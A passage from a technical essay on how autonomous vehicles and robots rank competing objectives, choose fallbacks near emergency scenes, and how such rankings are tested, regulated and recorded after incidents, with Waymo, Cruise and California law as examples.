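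The letter groups together failures that need different repairs. A car that drives past flares into a fire scene has failed to detect the flares or to understand what they mean, and no ranking of objectives will fix that. A car that recognises the scene but then stops in the only open lane has ranked stopping above the crew's access.

Freezing can also come from the choice of violation measures. A stationary car scores zero on collisions, lane departures and speeding, so these measures favour standing still, just as they favour a robotaxi that never leaves its depot. The planner needs a measure that grows while the car stands still, such as the number of seconds by which it delays an emergency vehicle. If reducing that delay ranks above lane keeping and finishing the trip, the best trajectory can be to reverse the way the car came or put two wheels on an empty kerb. The car would have to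 do this at walking pace, because firefighters may be on foot behind it, and it should not cross a hose on the road.

### New rules in Texas and California

Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in June 2026. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and the state will supervise their fleets more closely. A response plan is useful mainly because the company has to write down beforehand what the car does when a police officer signals to it.

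California has gone further by setting time limits. In April 2026 it approved a broad set of rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must answer a call from emergency crews within 30 seconds and clear its cars from an active emergency zone within two minutes of an order to leave, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

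Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2028, adds fines. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, a company may have to pay up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an ambulance, fire engine or police car for more than 30 minutes after officials have asked for a technician. Other violations carry fines of up to $5,000.

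Half an hour is a very long time for someone in cardiac arrest. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill was stricter about some obstructions. Companies had five minutes to move a car that could still drive, and 30 minutes if staff had to come out or tow it, counted from when the obstruction was detected. Under the enacted bill, the time limit for the fine starts only when an official asks for a technician, so the biggest penalty applies to the slow recovery of a stranded car. Only the two-minute rule puts pressure on companies to move a working car quickly.

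For driverless commercial cars without manual controls, the same law requires remote staff to be able to do what an emergency official asks: put the car in neutral so that people can push it, move it as directed, or switch it off and keep it still until further notice. The official's instructions therefore take priority over the decisions of the car's software, whereas each company used to decide this ranking for itself. This seems right in most cases, because a firefighter standing next to the car can see whether somebody is under it. But an officer directing traffic from 50 metres away can't, so after a collision the remote operator should ask whether anybody is under the car before moving it. The German rule that a car must not carry out dangerous orders would also help.

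No federal performance standard covers this yet. NHTSA has begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles and its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017, according to *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the July letter.

### Closed lanes and a traffic break

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because of two incidents. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes an official statement that three of the company's cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101 on 5 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 6 November another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in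 front of it to make it slow down.

Waymo said the closure incident involved no injuries or collisions, but its description of the episodes as "largely isolated" is hard to accept for the closures. The company had already paused freeway rides in May, and a recall report in June described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It then resumed service, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the earlier repairs had not worked. Three cars entering the same closure also suggests a shared cause, as expected when they run the same software. Potter doesn't establish whether the cars missed the cones or detected them and drove in anyway, so the fault could lie in perception or in ranking. The department wants proof that the system can "detect and respond to" construction zones, which covers both.

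Waymo also cites an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. The two findings are compatible because crash figures don't include a car that passes a road crew at speed without hitting anyone, even if it put the workers in serious danger.

In a traffic break, patrol cars weave across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them so that people ahead can clear debris or a wreck. There may be no cones or signs. A planner that treats the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle will look for a way past, which would be correct behind a slow lorry. The planner needs another objective, a rule against overtaking police who are holding traffic, ranked well above progress.

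Stopping would have been wrong here too, because a car that halts in a freeway lane behind a moving patrol car becomes a new obstacle for everyone following. The best fallback is to match the patrol car's speed and stay behind it. The car is then in a stable state while still moving, which the SAE definition doesn't allow for.

Waymo responded by taking its driverless cars off freeways in every city, including those outside California, where the order doesn't apply. This fleet-wide fallback also moves risk. It makes road workers on the freeway safer, but trips that used to take the freeway now run along streets with more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians.

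### Why cutting power can hurt someone

Robots in factories and warehouses usually have a red emergency stop button. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately;
- category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power;
- category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

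ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop button to trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop. Both end with the power off, which is suitable for a machine like a circular saw.

A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. If someone presses the stop button because a child has run up to it, a category 0 stop lets the robot fall, possibly onto the child. When a rigid column 1.7 metres tall topples, its top hits the ground at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. A real robot would fold at the knees and hit more slowly, but it may weigh as much as an adult. A robot that balances on two wheels has the same weakness, and a four-legged robot has it to a lesser degree.

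A controlled stop is better. The robot can crouch or kneel, away from the nearest person if possible, and cut its power once it is on the ground. But people press an emergency stop when they no longer trust the machine, and kneeling depends on the same joints and perhaps the same faulty software. One solution, borrowed from NASA's safety layer, is a small, separate controller that can only lower the robot, plus a timer that cuts the power if the robot isn't down within a couple of seconds. Even this can fail, so people should normally stay far enough away that the robot couldn't hit them if it fell.

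When a robot arm loses power, brakes clamp its joints so that it doesn't drop. If the arm has pinned someone against a wall, the brakes keep the person trapped. Turning the power back on to move the arm may crush them if the software resumes its task. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots (current edition 2025), therefore requires a way to move the joints without drive power in an emergency. But releasing the brakes on a raised arm can let it fall, so whoever releases them has to support the arm first. A lifting robot in a care home similarly needs a manual way to lower a patient if it shuts down while holding them in the air.

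The standards for robot arms are written for a base that stays put. By 2025 an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that rely on active control to keep their balance. These robots can fall when their power is cut, so the group has to decide when one may keep its power on after somebody has asked it to stop. A sensible rule would require the robot to stop its task at once in every case, but keep its motors on until nobody can be hurt by the fall.

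### Questions for choosing a fallback

The cases suggest an order in which a designer could have the machine check its situation:

1. Could a person be under, against or held by the machine? If so, it should not drive, and should make only movements that relieve pressure on them, preferably after someone has looked.
2. Would stopping, or cutting the power, itself injure somebody? If so, it should first get into a position where it can stop safely.
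3. Is it in the way of emergency crews, or has an official told it what to do? If so, it should clear the way or follow the instruction, unless that conflicts with the first two answers.
4. Who is at risk if it stays, and who is at risk if it moves, given what still works? It should take the option with the lower total risk, and avoid concentrating that risk on one person.
5. How soon can somebody help? It should count the risk for the whole of that time, and check again whenever the situation changes.

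In the Cruise crash, the software wasn't sure where the woman was, so the answer to the first question is that a person could be under the car, which is enough to keep the car still. If an ambulance for another patient then comes up behind, the car still doesn't move, because the first question takes priority over the third, and the crew has to go around or free the woman. The delay could harm the other patient, and staying still would be the wrong result if the car had only hit a bin, so a prompt check of the cameras matters here too.

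If a car is inside the closure on Route 101 and has touched nobody, the first question doesn't apply. The second doesn't apply if the car can brake gently, and the third doesn't because no official has yet given an instruction. That leaves the fourth question. Driving on puts workers on foot at risk, and rejoining the open lanes from behind the cones means merging from low speed into 65 mph traffic. Stopping near the start of the closure with the hazard lights on endangers fewer people than either, though a lorry may need to enter there. Staff can then call the highway patrol or the road crew and have someone guide the car out.

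The traffic break exposes a gap in the list. A machine works through these questions only after something triggers a fallback, and a planner that detected only a slow vehicle and an open lane beside it would have had no grounds to trigger one. Designers need to consider the triggers as carefully as the order of the questions. Emergency lights, people walking on a freeway, or a patrol car crossing several lanes should each start the check, even when the planner has a trajectory that breaks none of its rules.

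## Testing a ranking before and after deployment

The Waymo car that tried to pass patrol cars on Interstate 280 may have had a bad ranking, or it may have failed to follow a good one. Testers have to check for these two faults separately.

### Asking people which trajectory is better

One way to check the ranking itself is to compare it with people's judgements of ordinary driving. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) did this at the self-driving company Motional in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They simulated 92 traffic scenarios with several trajectories through each, for a total of 576 trajectories. Participants watched pairs of videos from the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. The 65 participants, Mechanical Turk workers with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, gave 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

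Experts had ranked 14 driving rules without seeing any of these judgements. Their rulebook couldn't compare 118 of the pairs. On the rest, it matched the participants' collective preference 78.9% of the time. The median participant matched it 84.1% of the time, so the rulebook did a little worse than a typical participant.

The team added a simple learned model to handle the pairs that the rulebook couldn't compare. The combined system matched the majority's choice 86.8% of the time when more than 90% of participants agreed, but only 57.4% of the time when the split was 60 to 40 or closer.

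The individual disagreements are more useful to a designer than the overall score. In one pair, the first trajectory came far too close to a vehicle on the right and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 participants preferred the second, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because it put staying on the correct side of the road above clearance. A tolerance for slight straying would fix this. In another pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one trajectory and a vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 participants preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that trajectory higher, but a machine-learning model that had matched the group more often overall (82.3%) ranked hitting the pedestrian higher.

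### How much agreement can justify

Agreement with the group is some evidence that people would find the car's driving reasonable. It is weaker evidence that the driving is safe, because speed is hard to judge from a simulated video and the images didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. The scenarios had sunny weather and no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. All the participants were experienced drivers, so people who encounter these cars only as pedestrians had no say in how close a car should come to them.

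*ScenicRules* retested the idea on the same judgements, using a rulebook that sorts its rules into ranked groups. The rulebook matched the participants' judgements 80.9% of the time. Choosing a separate order of groups for each scenario raised this to about 86%, but those orders were chosen to fit the existing judgements as closely as possible, so the method would probably do worse on new scenarios. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard order favoured a lane change to restore the gap, but most participants wanted the car to hold its course. The researchers attributed this preference to the pedestrians having closed the gap themselves.

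Sorting nearby vehicles into "front", "left" and "right" in a different way hardly changed overall agreement, but it changed which rule decided the comparison in 251 pairs. A ranking can evidently match people's choices for quite different reasons.

A smaller study shows how a bad ranking can score well. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to choose between two trajectories in each of seven scenarios. A strict ranking of safety, then distance from the target, then path length matched 84.9% of the 146 votes. A ranking that put distance from the target above safety matched just as many, because the two objectives didn't conflict in any scenario. The researchers call the result robust to the order of these objectives, but the test couldn't detect whether a ranking would sacrifice safety to reach the target.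 They recommend adding scenarios in which the objectives conflict directly.

### Gaps and loops

Testers can find some faults in a ranking before any car moves by using a program to list every pair of rules and report the unranked ones. Motional's 14 rules form 91 pairs, and the experts left four unranked. One of these, clearance on the left and clearance on the right, accounted for most of the 118 failed comparisons. It therefore makes sense to count how often each unranked pair causes a failure across many trajectories and settle the most frequent causes first.

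Loops are easier to miss because a rulebook that contains one is still valid. Suppose one engineer ranks clearance above lane keeping, a second ranks lane keeping above the speed limit, and a third ranks the speed limit above clearance. Because a pre-order is transitive, each rule then ranks at least as high as the other two, so all three share a rank and the three priorities are lost. A program should search for loops and flag them so that the engineers can confirm whether they meant a tie.

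A tolerance can create cycles between trajectories. The tester can check for them by giving the planner the same trajectories in several sequences and seeing whether it always picks the same one.

A ranking can pass all these checks and still produce a car that never starts driving, so people also have to review what the rules mean. This is difficult when engineers write the rules in temporal logic. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that give reason to doubt how well people can interpret such formulas. Reviewers would probably do better with example trajectories ranked from best to worst.

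### Proofs about a model

Tests cover only the situations someone tries. A model checker examines every sequence of events allowed by a simplified model of the machine and its surroundings, which has a finite number of states. It either confirms that a property always holds in the model or returns a counterexample. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) uses a model checker to check planned manoeuvres against traffic rules. For a ranking, a useful property to check would be that the car never crosses a solid line unless every trajectory that stays in its lane breaks a higher-ranked rule.

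Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that such a guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system. They describe a failure that a proof about the planner alone would have missed, because it arose from the interaction of three sensible components. The vehicle's planner generated paths, its safety system braked hard if the vehicle strayed from its path near an obstacle, and its steering controller limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed. In a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the vehicle couldn't steer fast enough, so it strayed from its path and braked. Slowing down tightened the steering limit further, so the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

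A proof also can't show that the ranking is good. Dennis and colleagues' proof about their robot was correct, for example, but the second human still usually fell into the hole.

### Rulebooks in a safety standard

The standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Engineers call safety from these hazards the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). If a car hits someone because its designers ranked the objectives badly, nothing has malfunctioned, so the crash falls under ISO 21448. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that manufacturers and approval authorities must both treat SOTIF as fundamental.

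The process in ISO 21448 starts with a description of what the vehicle should do. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rulebook as that description. Engineers can first test the rulebook alone by checking how it ranks sample trajectories. This separates errors in the specification from errors in the software that implements it. They then score the vehicle's driving against the rulebook in scenarios they know to be dangerous. In unfamiliar scenarios, engineers can use the number and rank of the rules the vehicle breaks to find the hardest scenarios and test them further.

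In one version of the parked-car problem, the rulebook ranks clearance first, then lane keeping, then reaching the goal without delay. On the best trajectory, the car moves over and passes if the lane is wide enough, and otherwise stops behind the parked car and stays there. Designers who want the car to pass in a narrow lane must change the rules, for example by requiring a smaller gap at low speed.

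*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) lists rulebooks among the methods that support ISO 21448. But the standard doesn't specify how a car should behave, so a company could follow its process carefully and still choose a poor ranking. Collin and colleagues assume that the car has perfect information and don't consider their method sufficient to demonstrate safety.

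### A test plan for clearance and lane keeping

The lane-width example can become a test that makes two objectives conflict. Suppose a designer ranks avoiding collisions first, then not getting stuck for more than 30 seconds, then keeping one metre from parked vehicles, then staying behind a solid line. Gaps within 10 centimetres of the best available one count as equal to it. The test car is 1.9 metres wide and passes at 5 m/s, and the parked vehicle takes up 2 metres of the lane.

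With a full metre of clearance, the car fits inside a lane at least 4.9 metres wide. The tolerance lowers this to 4.8 metres.

| Scenario | Value varied | Expected choice | Where it should flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | Lane width, 4.0 to 5.4 m | Cross the line if the lane is narrow, stay behind it if wide | 4.8 m |
| Oncoming car at 14 m/s, lane 4.4 m wide | Its distance when the test car would cross, 60 to 240 m | Wait if it is near, cross if it is far | 142 m |
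| Empty road, lane 4.4 m wide | Length of the parked vehicle, 4 to 16 m | Cross every time | Nowhere |

The 142-metre figure is based on the assumption that the test car spends six seconds over the line. In that time, the test car travels 30 metres and the oncoming car travels 84. A two-second safety margin adds another 28 metres.

The third scenario distinguishes a strict ranking from a weighted sum. With a weighted sum, the car might cross the line for a hatchback but squeeze past a lorry.

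The tester should write down the expected choices first, then run each setting many times with slightly different starting positions. Faults are easier to locate if the tester checks the ranking on hand-drawn trajectories, then the planner in simulation, and then the car on a closed track. If the car's choice changes at 4.8 metres in simulation but at 4.5 on the track, the car is probably overestimating the room it has. If the car never crosses the line, a safety filter may be treating the line as an absolute limit. If the car keeps switching between choices during a single run, its decision is unstable.

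### Searching for failures automatically

A plan like this covers only conflicts that somebody thought of. Search software varies speeds, distances and braking, checks which rules the car breaks, and uses the results to choose the next settings. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) extended this kind of search to rulebooks.

*ScenicRules* applied it to two driving programs in 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from collision reports published by California's DMV. Both programs broke at least one rule in more than three-quarters of the runs. In one scenario, an oncoming car turned left across the test car's path. With some settings the test car failed to yield and collided, and with others it swerved and left the road.

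A car may break a rule and still obey its ranking, because every available trajectory may break at least one. Xiao and colleagues' pass/fail test allows for this by failing a car only if a search finds a better trajectory. They suggest a "provisional pass" when that trajectory is only slightly better. A full pass still depends on the quality of the search, since a weak solver will overlook better trajectories.

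### Crash rates and rare conflicts

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The difference is 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026), which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

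This is good evidence that the cars crash less, but most of the benefit could come from paying constant attention and braking early, in situations where no objectives conflict. Suppose that once every 20 million miles, the cars faced a conflict in which a bad ranking would lead to an injury that a good one would prevent. The bad ranking would add about 14 injury crashes to the 185, which is about as much as a count of that size varies by chance, and the reduction would still be about 81%.

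Crash figures also leave out cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. When a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her, the dragging would not add to the count, because the impact had already injured her.

Collin and colleagues add that after a software change, it is unclear how far earlier miles apply to the new version. They recommend tracking violations of high-ranked rules, which show up much sooner than serious crashes. An operator could also count how often the system sacrificed each objective for each of the others. If a vehicle started sacrificing lane keeping for comfort after an update, engineers could find out within days.

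### What to record and disclose after an incident

A list of broken rules isn't enough to show which rule prevailed. If a car crossed a solid line, outsiders also need to know that staying behind it would have left only 20 centimetres beside a parked car. For each planning cycle around an incident, the operator should therefore keep:

- the version of the ranking, measures and tolerances in use;
- the labels and probabilities the car gave to nearby objects;
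- the chosen trajectory and the rejected ones, with their scores on every objective;
- the objective that decided between the chosen trajectory and the runner-up;
- whether the planner, a safety filter or a remote worker made the final decision.

Storing the scores is practical, since 20 trajectories scored on 12 objectives ten times a second produce 144,000 numbers a minute, or roughly half a megabyte. The algorithm of Xiao and colleagues already returns the rules it relaxed along with each trajectory.

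Collin and colleagues base the score on what happened rather than on the car's own estimates, so that third parties can observe whether the car broke a rule. Investigators need both scores. If the planner predicted a one-metre gap and the real gap was 20 centimetres, the fault lies in perception, prediction or control. If it predicted 20 centimetres and went ahead, they should examine the ranking and the alternatives available to it. The record should also cover near misses. It should continue until somebody has released the car, because Cruise's first account of its crash left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

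An end-to-end network may have no such scores to record. Investigators can replay the scene in simulation and change one detail at a time, but this only suggests what the network was trading off.

Existing requirements concentrate on what the vehicle did, but a report that describes only the event can't show which objective prevailed. Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act, as passed in 2021, requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data such as its position, speed, acceleration and commands from outside. The duty applies to accidents, near-accidents, unplanned lane changes and evasive manoeuvres, where a ranking is most likely to matter. The required data don't include rejected trajectories. In the United States, NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving, and California collects reports on collisions and stoppages.

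Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring companies to file their ranking before deployment and to state, after each serious incident, which objective took priority over which. The order of a dozen groups of rules reveals very little about how a planner works, though companies may object that their software is a trade secret. Investigators should get the full record, while the public version can leave out video and other details that identify the people involved.
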